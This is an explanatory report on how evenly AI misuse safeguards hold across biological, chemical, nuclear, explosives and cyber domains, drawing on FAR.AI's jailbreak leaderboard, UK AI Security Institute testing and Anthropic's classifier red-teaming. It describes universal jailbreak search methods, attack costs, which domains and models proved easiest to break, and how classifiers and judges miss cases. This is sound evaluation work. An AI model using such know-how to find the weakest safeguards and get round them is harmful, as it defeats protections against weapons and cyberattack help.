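# Measuring whether AI safeguards hold evenly across biology, chemistry, cyber and other harm domains

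## What it means for safeguards to hold evenly

Large language models answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer system. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are any measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. These range from refusals trained into the model to separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. Testers group harmful uses into harm domains and test each domain separately. The usual domains are biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

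Safeguards hold evenly when they are equally hard to defeat in every harm domain, after accounting for differences in the tests. Often they do not hold evenly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, which a government team tested by posing as attackers. On a single model, the team needed far more expert time to break the safeguards against biological misuse than those against other misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the times as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

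Such a gap matters because an attacker needs only the weakest domain that serves their purpose. An average hides that domain. A model that fails 10% of the time in each of five domains has the same average failure rate as one that fails 50% of the time in one domain and never in the other four. Model rankings can also change from one risk category to the next, as they did in *Who Judges the Judges* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark.

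### The basic terms, in a bookshop

Suppose a bookshop runs a chat assistant that must never reveal how a novel ends, and let detective novels and romances stand for two harm domains. A customer asks who killed the colonel, and the assistant declines to answer. The customer asks again in a different way and gets the murderer's name. The second way of asking is a jailbreak, which is a way of making a harmful request that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. If it gets the assistant to reveal the endings of most detective novels in the shop, it is a universal jailbreak for that domain, even if it never works on a romance.

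Studies differ on how many malicious requests an attack must succeed on to count as working on "most" of them. The UK AI Security Institute requires an attack to work across a range of malicious requests. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of frontier models by the research organisation FAR.AI, sets the threshold at 75% of the test requests in a domain.

To measure how well the assistant keeps endings secret, a tester tries to get it to reveal the endings of 20 detective novels and 20 romances. A judge, which may be a person but is often another language model, then reads the 40 replies and decides which ones give the ending away. Two judges may disagree about a hard case such as "Keep an eye on the gardener." The attack success rate is the share of attacked requests that draw a harmful answer, as scored by a judge. If the judge counts 3 giveaways among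 the detective novels and 9 among the romances, the attack success rates are 15% and 45%.

The assistant can also err by refusing legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, it might refuse to tell a customer who wrote the book. If the shop's assistant refused every request, its attack success rate would be zero, but it would be useless to customers.

### The layers of a safeguard

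A model that a company hosts on its own servers can have four layers of safeguard.

Trained refusal is part of the model itself. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, and the refusals carry over to requests that resemble the examples. Suppose a bookshop trains its model not to reveal endings. If all the examples come from detective novels, the model may still answer "Do they marry in the end?" about a romance.

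An input classifier is a separate program that scores each request before the model answers it. An output classifier scores the reply before the user sees it. Both depend on what their builders designed them to look for. For example, an output classifier that blocks spoilers by searching for the murderer's name would miss a reply that reveals the wedding at the end of a romance. According to the UK AI Security Institute, developers may design a monitoring model against only one category of request, which leaves harmful answers in the other categories much easier to get.

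Account-level controls act on the person asking. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes access controls as approaches that govern who can use a model. Account-level controls also include detecting and banning malicious users. They can also differ by domain. For example, a developer could offer advanced cyber help to vetted security staff but deny the equivalent biology help to everyone. A tester who only sends prompts and scores replies will see little of these controls.

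Other inventories group safeguards differently. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists five practices, including filtering the data a model is first trained on and testing the model before release.

Developers stack layers of safeguards so that one failure does less damage, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. Stacking can also easily make protection uneven when a layer covers only some domains. Suppose trained refusal lets through 20% of jailbreak attempts in both chemistry and biology, and the developer adds an output classifier for biology that catches three quarters of what gets through. The share that gets through falls to 5% in biology but stays at 20% in chemistry, even though the model itself treats the two domains alike.

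Developers do not build every classifier for every domain, partly because domains differ in how much legitimate use they have. The UK AI Security Institute notes that domains with few benign applications are easier to defend because blocking requests in them harms honest users less. Cyber is harder because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, finding a weakness in a system helps both the attacker who wants to exploit it and the defender who wants to patch it, so a filter that stops one will often stop the other.

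Outsiders can rarely see which layer covers which domain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards. The full stack is in place only where the company runs the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can switch off the classifiers and cheaply strip out the trained refusals, so a domain that looked well defended on the company's servers may no longer have any defence.

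### Three meanings of "even"

In the plainest sense, safeguards hold evenly if attacks succeed at the same rate in every domain. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, compared twelve models this way, with about 80 requests in each of five categories. Under attack, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave harmful answers to 88.3% of cybercrime requests and 54.4% of requests on topics close to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The rates for the much larger DeepSeek-V3 were 14.8% and 6.3%.

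Even this simple meaning requires a choice of scale. Qwen is more uneven than DeepSeek in percentage points, with a gap of 34 compared with 8.5. But DeepSeek is more uneven as a ratio, because its cybercrime rate is 2.3 times its CBRN rate, compared with 1.6 times for Qwen. DeepSeek's gap is also small enough to be sampling error.

"Even" can also mean that an attacker must spend equal time or money to get past each safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute measures how many hours of expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues measure the attacker's cost in dollars, and found that it varied more than a hundredfold between frontier models.

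Holding evenly can also mean that every domain meets a minimum standard, even if some exceed it by a wide margin. Timm and colleagues propose that every frontier model should at least resist a set of widely available jailbreak techniques, though they caution that this does not make a model secure. In the approach Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe in *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, a developer estimates the effort needed to get past the safeguards, then uses that estimate in a quantitative model of the risk of harm to argue that the risk is low.

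Safeguards can easily be even in one of these senses but not in another. The table shows four invented models, with their rates from a fixed set of attacks and the hours of expert work to a first universal jailbreak. The threshold is four hours in every domain.

| Model | Success rate, biology / cyber | Expert hours, biology / cyber | Equal rates? | Equal cost? | Above the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
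| A | 30% / 30% | 9 / 0.5 | yes | no | no |
| B | 2% / 12% | 6 / 6 | no | yes | yes |
| C | 1% / 8% | 40 / 5 | no | no | yes |
| D | 60% / 60% | 0.2 / 0.2 | yes | yes | no |

Model A can have the same attack success rate in biology and cyber even if only cyber has a universal jailbreak. Suppose a tester runs ten attacks on 100 requests in each domain. In biology, each attack works on a different set of 30 requests, so the success rate is 30% and no attack is close to universal. In cyber, three attacks work on all 100 requests and the other seven work on none. The success rate is also 30%, but an attacker who tries the ten in turn will soon find a universal jailbreak.

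Model D's safeguards are perfectly even but worthless. Model C's are uneven in both senses, yet it is probably safer than A or D, so evenness may not be the right goal. A report that calls a model's safeguards "uneven" should at least specify in which sense.

### Why a gap between two scores is hard to read

Refusal rates are already known to differ by category. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models on 5,694 prompts covering 314 risk categories, which were drawn from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Average refusal rates ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet. Models refused hate speech most consistently, but even the Claude 3 family refused less than 20% of requests for advice in regulated industries such as medicine, finance and law. That low rate may not be a gap in the safeguards, since people ask models about their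 medicines and leases every day and most developers want those questions answered. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the company policies, as well as the models, may need revising.

A gap between domains where the harm is graver is also hard to attribute to the safeguard. Suppose attacked chemistry requests succeed 20% of the time and biology requests 5%. With 80 requests in each domain, that is 16 successes against 4, and a 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly 5 to 25 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The gap may still come from the safeguard, the difficulty or ambiguity of the requests, how well the attacks suit each domain, or the judge, and any mixture of these could produce the same two percentages.

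Most readers will assume a weaker safeguard explains these figures, and they may be right. In the example of stacked layers, the same figures resulted from having a biology classifier but no chemistry counterpart.

Differences in failure rates between domains may also come from the requests used to test them. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts, where failure rates in some categories were 80% or more even before any attack. One of the prompts asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed.

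Chemistry is prone to this problem because so much of it is also used in industry and taught in school. When Timm and colleagues had outside experts rate their test requests, the experts disagreed more about chemistry and explosives than about the other domains. If 15 in every 100 chemistry requests are really textbook questions that the model rightly answers, they account for nearly all of the 15-point gap. Sending the requests without any attack is a partial check. When Timm and colleagues did this, the models refused almost all of them, which makes the textbook explanation less likely for their data but doesn't show how harmful the answers would have been.

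Pal's study put requests derived from one benchmark into attacks from one published collection, and the remaining requests into attacks from another. A category that drew more of its requests from one benchmark was therefore tested with a different mix of attacks, perhaps a more effective one.

The number of tries matters even more. A request that succeeds with probability *p* on one try succeeds at least once in *K* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 5% for both biology and chemistry, a tester who tries each biology request once and each chemistry request four times will report success rates of about 5% and 19%, even though the model has no gap between the two. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled fifty replies to each plain, unattacked prompt from the model Llama 2 7B with its randomness turned up, and counted a prompt as a success if any reply was harmful. The success rate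 was 83%, compared with 88% for the best purpose-built jailbreak in an earlier study, which used a different judge.

Last, the judge. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of true successes that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless replies that the judge wrongly flags. The rate the tester can expect to measure is

*m* = *t* · *a* + *f* · (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail 50% of the time, and a judge that correctly classifies about 80% of the replies from each. The measured failure rates are 60% and 46%, despite the judge's equal accuracy, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. For the system measured at 60%, it catches 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of the harmless ones. For the system measured at 46%, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%.

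The same algebra applies when comparing two domains instead of two systems, and real judges do have different error rates across domains. When checked against human labels, the automated judge that Timm and colleagues used missed about a third of the true successes in biology and 11% in cyber. It wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless replies in chemistry, more than in any other domain. Suppose the true success rate is 8% in both biology and chemistry. If the judge missed a third of successes in biology and raised no false alarms there, it would report a rate of about 5%. If it had its 7.6% false alarm rate in chemistry and missed 24% of successes, its overall miss rate across domains, it would report about 13%. The judge's errors alone would then produce half of the imagined gap.

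The problem also appears in Pal's data on real models. In ten of the twelve models, cybercrime and fraud requests both succeeded more often than misinformation and CBRN requests. Pal suggests that safety training may cover the latter two more densely, but leaves the cause open. The difference could also come from how plainly harmful the prompts look, how well the judge scores each category, or how requests were sorted into categories, which was done partly by keyword. Whatever the cause, a team that tested only the CBRN requests would have missed the categories where these models failed most.

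## FAR.AI's test of frontier models in five domains

The mix of attacks differed between Pal's categories, which makes the gaps between them hard to interpret. Timm and colleagues avoided this by using the same attacks in every domain. In June and July 2026 they tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Two of the models were easy to break in four domains but did not break in biology. The team also published data on the judge's errors and on the requests that developers block, so readers can check how much of this gap the test itself might have produced.

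### How the test works

The team assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of the five usual harm domains. Half of the requests in each domain openly state a harmful purpose. The other half are technical questions that mention no purpose but which the team considered to have little or no legitimate use. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted the technical questions, and two outside experts rated each one.

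The team combined 67 attack techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into 1,500 variants. Software picked 1,000 of these at random from more than 100 million possible combinations. One experienced tester put together the other 500, favouring techniques that tend to work. None of the variants changes in response to the model's replies, although attacks that do so can be much more effective. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explains that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

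Trying every variant on every request would take 540,000 attempts per model, so the team filtered the variants in three stages:

1. The team tries each variant on 8 requests per domain. The variant advances in a domain if it gets harmful answers to at least 4 of them.
2. Each variant that advances faces 24 new requests in that domain, and must succeed on at least 12.
3. The remaining variants run on all 72 requests in the domain. A variant that succeeds on at least 75% of them, or 54 out of 72, counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

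The team never pools requests across domains, so a variant can advance in chemistry and drop out in biology.

On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random variants and 385 of the expert's were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the numbers were 18 and 231. Successful random variants tended to work in a single domain, while many of the expert's worked in three or more. The team found no universal jailbreak in any domain for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

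FAR.AI uses the test to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a model's safeguards must stop every known or easily discovered version of these attacks from reliably getting usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model must meet the standard in each domain, so Gemini's strength in biology does not make up for its weakness in chemistry. Timm and colleagues chose a level that developers can reach with publicly described defences that several companies already use, so failing the standard is more informative than passing it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

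### What a universal jailbreak costs

An attacker may need only one universal jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to find the first one:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
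| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

These are modelled costs for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and a list of variants. The attacker takes the variants in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If a variant succeeds on at least half, the attacker tests it on more requests, up to a total of 103, which is about how many it takes to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one. The attacker stops at the first variant that passes the full test. The expected cost is roughly

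cost = *c* · (8 + 95*s*) · *n* · *r*,

where *c* is the average price of one attempt, *s* is the share of variants that pass the 8-request screen, and *n* is the number of variants the attacker can expect to go through before finding a universal one. The 95 is the number of further attempts needed to reach 103. The last factor, *r*, is at least 1 and corrects for near-duplicates. Ten working variants built on one idea are harder to stumble on than ten unrelated ones, so they should not make a model look ten times easier to break.

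Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, a tenth of the variants pass the screen, and one variant in 200 is universal. Each variant then takes an average of 17.5 attempts, or 35 cents. At that rate, 200 variants cost $70, and a duplication factor of 1.5 raises the total to $105.

If the search finds no universal jailbreak, there is no estimate of *n* to put into the formula. The cost is then a censored value, meaning that only its lower limit is known. Timm and colleagues set this limit with the rule of three: after *N* failures and no successes, the true success rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. In the example, 1,000 failed variants would mean, at that confidence level, that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 are universal. The attacker should then expect to try at least 333 variants, at a cost of about $117 before any correction for duplicates. This limit depends on the price of an attempt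 and the length of the search, as well as on the strength of the safeguards.

The $14,200 figure does not seem to be a separate limit for each model and domain. It is the same in all twelve unbroken combinations, even though the formula uses each model's own prices. It also stays the same for an attacker who skips the 8-request screen, although skipping it raises the cost of breaking Grok in chemistry from $102 to $719. It is safer to read "over $14,200" as "no break found" than as the cost of breaking a model's biology safeguards.

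We can estimate a rough lower limit for Grok in biology from a simpler measure the team also reports, the amount spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5 this average is $58, so the whole search, which found 63 jailbreaks, must have cost about $3,700. If a fifth of that went on biology, the team spent about $730 there and found nothing, so by the rule of three the average cost of a biology jailbreak is probably above $240. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the average for Grok in cyber at $24. On these figures, biology is at least ten times as expensive to break as cyber, whereas the table implies a factor of at least 69.

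Biology is the only domain that differs clearly from the rest on every measure. The order of the other four depends on the measure. For Grok, cyber is the cheapest domain by average spending, at $24, but the most expensive of the four by the modelled cost in the table, at $206. That could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were near-duplicates, since only the modelled cost corrects for them. For Gemini, chemistry is cheapest if the attacker screens variants first, and explosives is cheapest otherwise. Timm and colleagues found that the ranking of models did not change when they varied the settings of their cost model. However, they used each model's median cost across the five domains, so this check does not show whether the ranking of domains is stable.

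### Random attacks, expert attacks and a new version of Grok

The expert's choice of techniques raised the success rates but hardly changed which domains were weakest. Timm and colleagues compared the success rates of the random and expert variants across ten combinations, the five domains on each of Grok and Gemini, and found a rank correlation of 0.93. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ten combinations ranked in the same order for both sets.

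This makes it unlikely that the biology gap comes from one person's habits in choosing attacks. It does not rule out other faults in the test, because both sets draw on the same techniques, requests and judge. For example, if the judge often failed to recognise harmful biology answers, biology safeguards would look strong in both searches, and the correlation would still be high.

The change from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is better evidence. Ten of the expert's variants were universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and the random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. The attacks, requests and judge were the same for both versions, so the drop in biology is probably due to a change SpaceXAI made to its biology safeguards.

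Chance is a possible explanation, though not a very good one. If the two versions were equally weak in biology, a variant that broke only one of them would be equally likely to break either, and all ten would break the older version about once in 1,000 times. But the variants share techniques, and if the ten amounted to only three independent ideas, the probability would be one in eight. The team also let Grok 4.5 write longer answers than Grok 4.3, but that should, if anything, have made harmful answers more complete and easier for the judge to count.

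### Which requests the developers block

Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without an attack and recorded how often the developer's system blocked it before the model produced an answer. In the table below, the first percentage is for technical questions and the second for openly harmful requests.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
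|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% / 0% | 81% / 100% | 20% / 3% | 6% / 11% | 81% / 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% / 0% | 97% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 39% / 39% | 81% / 83% | 3% / 8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Gemini's system blocks almost every biology request but no cyber requests, which the model itself has to refuse. Models mostly refused the requests that got through, so a 0% block rate does not mean that Gemini helps anyone who asks about cyberattacks.

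The pattern matches the costs closely. Gemini and Grok block most plain requests only in biology, which is also the only domain where the team could not break them. Across all four models, the system blocks at least 80% of both kinds of request in nine of the 20 combinations of model and domain. The team broke none of those nine, but broke eight of the other eleven. The Gemini and Grok results are what one would expect if Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had built an input classifier for biology and left the other domains mainly to trained refusal.

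GPT-5.6 Sol does not fully fit this explanation. Its system blocks hardly any chemistry or explosives requests, yet the team found no universal jailbreak in either domain. Something else must be protecting the model there, perhaps better-trained refusals or a classifier that checks its answers or reasoning. The blocking figures would not show such protection because they count only requests stopped before the model starts to answer.

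Grok's system blocked 39% of plain chemistry requests. If it had blocked the same share under attack, even an otherwise perfect attack would have succeeded on only about 61% of requests, well below the 75% threshold. But chemistry is Grok's cheapest domain in the cost table, so the attacks must have got many requests past the filter. Blocking rates for plain requests therefore show where a developer has put a filter, but not how well it holds up under attack.

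The filter and the resistance to jailbreaks may also have a common cause. A company that worries most about biological weapons may build a biology classifier and also train the model on more biology refusals. Either could have stopped the attacks. Testing the same model with the classifier switched off would separate the two explanations, but only the developer can do that. Blocking rates for Grok 4.3 would also help, but Timm and colleagues report them only for the four newest models. If Grok 4.3's system rarely blocked biology requests, a new classifier would be the obvious explanation for the drop from ten jailbreaks to none.

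### Could the judge have hidden biology jailbreaks?

The judge is GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. An answer counts as a success only if the judge finds that it complies with the request, stays on the subject, and contains at least half of the harmful details on a checklist for that request. To check the judge, members of FAR.AI's testing team labelled 600 answers by hand. They then reviewed the 84 on which the judge had disagreed with them, without seeing either label, and changed 18 of the human labels.

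The judge missed true successes most often in biology, the one domain where neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro broke:

| Domain | True successes the judge missed | Expected score of an attack that always works | Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 (33%) | 67% | neither broke |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 (27%) | 73% | both broke |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 (23%) | 77% | both broke |
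| Chemical | 8 of 42 (19%) | 81% | both broke |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11%) | 89% | both broke |

Suppose a biology attack gets a harmful answer to all 72 requests. If the judge misses a third of them, it counts 48 successes, or 67%, and the attack falls short of the 54 required. An equally successful cyber attack would score about 64 and pass. So the judge's errors alone could, in principle, make a model appear to break in cyber but never in biology, even if its safeguards were equally useless in both.

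The real results do not fit a constant miss rate across attacks. An explosives attack that always worked would score 73% on average, which is also too low, yet Grok 4.5 and Gemini both broke in explosives. Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Luck could explain a few of these. If the judge missed each success independently with a probability of one third, a perfect biology attack would still reach 54 about 8% of the time. But ten such passes would require around 120 perfect attacks among the expert's 500, and an attack that really worked on 90% of requests would pass less than 1% of the time. It is much more likely that the judge misses many successes for some attacks or requests and few for others.

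The 33% is also hard to apply to any single attack because of how the team chose answers to check. All the true successes came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini, and for these models the team picked equal numbers of answers that the judge had counted as successes and as failures. In biology, all 40 answers counted as successes were real successes, as were 20 of the 40 counted as failures.

Suppose half of the biology responses that the judge marks as failures are really successes, whatever the attack's score. An attack that scores 54 out of 72 then has 18 marked failures, 9 of which are really successes. Its true score is 63, so the judge has missed only 14% of its successes. That would explain how Grok 4.3 could fail the biology test ten times. But an attack that scores 36 would really have succeeded on 54 requests, enough to be universal. If any biology attacks on Grok 4.5 or Gemini scored between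 50% and 75%, some may be universal jailbreaks that the test didn't count.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed jailbreaks, but argue that this does not affect comparisons between models because the judge's miss rates for Gemini and Grok 4.3 were similar, at 25% and 23%. This is a reasonable defence of the model ranking, but it does not apply to comparisons between domains, where the miss rates range from 11% to 33%. The team also did not check the judge on answers from Grok 4.5.

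The blocking data don't depend on the judge, because a block can be recorded without assessing how harmful an answer is. Gemini blocked 97% to 100% of the requests in biology and 0% in cyber, so its safeguards do treat the two domains differently. These rates don't show that the biology attacks failed, because the requests in this part of the test were not disguised. An attack might get past the filter and draw out a harmful answer, which the judge might then miss.

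A result from outside FAR.AI offers some support: as Davies reported, the UK AI Security Institute took far longer to break a model's biology safeguards than its others. The institute measured time instead of counting variants that passed a threshold, so its result does not depend on the FAR.AI judge's errors or the 75% cut-off. The combined evidence makes it likely that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to break in biology than in the other domains, but how much harder is unclear. People could relabel the answers to the highest-scoring biology attacks to get a better estimate. Relabelling all 72 answers for each of the top ten attacks on both models would take 1,440 labels, about twice as many as FAR.AI has already collected.

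### Disputed requests in chemistry and explosives

Biology safeguards could also look strong because the requests in other domains are less harmful. The outside experts rated each technical question on whether it made scientific sense, whether it could do harm beyond ordinary legitimate use, and whether someone could rephrase it innocently. They disagreed about the scientific sense and harm of some chemistry and explosives questions.

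Timm and colleagues give three replies. One is that every model, when asked to classify the requests, labelled all or nearly all of them harmful in every domain. But the team counted a blocked or refused classification as a "harmful" label, which weakens this check because a system that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

The plain requests are a better test. The team counted a request as answered if any of ten tries produced a harmful answer. Gemini answered none of the 36 technical chemistry questions. Its system blocked only 3% of the attempts, so the model itself was refusing them. Grok 4.5 also answered none in chemistry, but answered 4 of 36 in explosives and 7 of 36 in radiological and nuclear, a domain where the experts had agreed the questions were harmful. So the disputed questions were not the ones models answered most readily.

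The team's second reply is that a few doubtful requests cannot matter much when an attack has to succeed on 75% of them. The arithmetic mostly supports this. If 6 of the 72 chemistry requests were harmless and the model always answered them, an attack would need 48 of the remaining 66, or 73%, which is only slightly below 75%. If 20 were harmless, it would need 34 of 52, or 65%, which would matter more.

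Finally, an attack must also work on the openly harmful requests, which are much less ambiguous. Even if all 36 technical questions in chemistry were harmless and the model answered every one, the attack would still need harmful answers to 18 of the 36 openly harmful requests. No outside experts rated these requests, but a request that states a plan to hurt people seems unlikely to be a textbook question.

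The disputed requests cannot explain the whole pattern. The experts agreed as much about requests in the cyber domain and the radiological and nuclear domain as they did about biology, and the safeguards on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini failed in those two domains. At most, the dispute makes the safeguards for chemistry and explosives look somewhat weaker than they are.

### Other tests and later models

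A model may have a universal jailbreak even if FAR.AI found none in this test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It worked although cyber is one of the two domains where OpenAI's system blocked most plain requests.

FAR.AI has also tested models whose safeguards failed in every domain. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and terrorism. In November, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that this Chinese model complied with 0.3% of plain harmful requests but up to 99.4% under attack, and that its safeguards failed in every domain tested.

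DeepSeek and Kimi did not have biology safeguards that held up like those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini. That would make sense if a separate biology filter protects Grok 4.5 and Gemini. But the attacks on DeepSeek and Kimi were so effective that they could hide real differences between domains. Even if biology takes twice as much effort to break as cyber, an attack strong enough for both will score close to 100% in each. To find out whether such a model's safeguards are uneven, a tester would have to use weaker attacks or measure the effort needed to break each domain's safeguards.

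Timm and colleagues planned to update the leaderboard as companies released new models, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have released models since July. The biology gap may not have carried over to Google's newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, puts the chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon on a single attempt at 5.7% in chemistry and 6.2% in biology. Gray Swan used its own attacks and did not require a jailbreak to be universal, so it's unclear from these figures whether Google improved its chemistry safeguards or the two tests measure different things.

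## Classifiers built one domain at a time

Developers usually build a safeguard classifier to recognise one list of topics rather than harm in general, which may explain why biology is the only domain where Gemini and Grok block most plain requests. A classifier's coverage can narrow at each step, from the choice of threat to the way traffic reaches the finished classifier.

### From a threat to a working filter

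*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Anthropic built a filter for chemical weapons. By choosing that threat, the team excluded biology, cyber and every other domain before writing any rules.

The team then wrote a constitution, a plain-language list of what to block and what to let through. The "harmful" list covers obtaining, making and delivering the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and evading controls on those in Schedules 1 and 2. The list leaves out dangerous chemicals that are on neither schedule.

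The "harmless" list contains school chemistry and gardening advice, but also hacking into hospitals, creating ransomware and building bombs. The classifier leaves the harmful requests on this list to the model's trained refusals. When the team removed harmful requests about other subjects from the training data, the classifier got worse at its own task, so building a good chemistry classifier of this kind involves training it to let cyberattack requests through.

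A version of Claude without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each topic in the constitution. Software translated and paraphrased them and added known jailbreaks, so the classifier would recognise a topic in many forms. But the model writes no examples of a threat that isn't listed in the constitution.

Sharma and colleagues used the examples to fine-tune two language models, one to classify inputs and the other to classify outputs. The output classifier scores the answer while the model is still writing it, and cuts it off if the score gets too high. Both classifiers worked best when the team started from a model with no safety training. They suggest that safety training gives a model broad ideas of harm, such as that every discussion of explosives is dangerous, and that these ideas conflict with a narrow definition.

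Someone must also choose the score at which the system blocks content. Anthropic chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within set limits on false alarms. For example, the classifiers could wrongly block at most an extra 0.5% of multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

That limit applies to all subjects together, so a classifier can stay within it while blocking many requests in a rare subject. The finished filter raised refusals on Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, but it blocked another 3.4% of chemistry conversations. It also wrongly blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In a subject as common as programming, false alarms at those rates would probably exceed the limit.

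The last step is routing. Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, so developers often run a lighter screen first and pass on only the messages that look suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two such screens. OpenAI's first screen for GPT-5 checks whether the content is related to biology, so a request about hacking never reaches the closer check. Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak attempt, but its scope is not much broader because Anthropic trained it on examples from a constitution about CBRN weapons.

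### What Anthropic's tests measured

Before the chemistry filter, Anthropic tested a prototype that covered all CBRN weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the system, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the system to answer ten set questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

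None of the 113 reports they submitted had answers to all ten questions, but nine had answers to more than six. Any with at least eight answers would count as universal under the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues use, so the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the definition. Safeguards can also be uneven within a domain, as well as between domains. Only four reports had an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had an answer to the easiest.

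The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later CBRN version refused about 1.74%. The chemical-weapons filter, built with the same method, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. This suggests that a broader constitution causes more false alarms, although the two constitutions may differ in other ways. In automated tests on ten chemical-weapons questions, the narrower filter stopped more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

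Cunningham and colleagues sharply reduced the compute needed to run the classifiers. They first replaced the input classifier with one that reads each answer together with the request, because attackers had found ways to make the two look harmless separately. They then added a first stage that uses little compute. In the final version, this stage is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores the activations the model already computes while writing. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a larger classifier.

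People tried to jailbreak each version into answering eight CBRN questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it drew out answers to at least six of them, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Compute, relative to the oldest | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
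| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is far clearer than the gain in robustness. The rate of high-risk jailbreaks fell from 18.7 to 5.1 per million attempts, but the lower rate is based on a single jailbreak. If the oldest and newest systems were equally easy to break, the newest would still account for at most one of their 14 combined jailbreaks about 15% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions during the programme. No participant found a jailbreak that got the third system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

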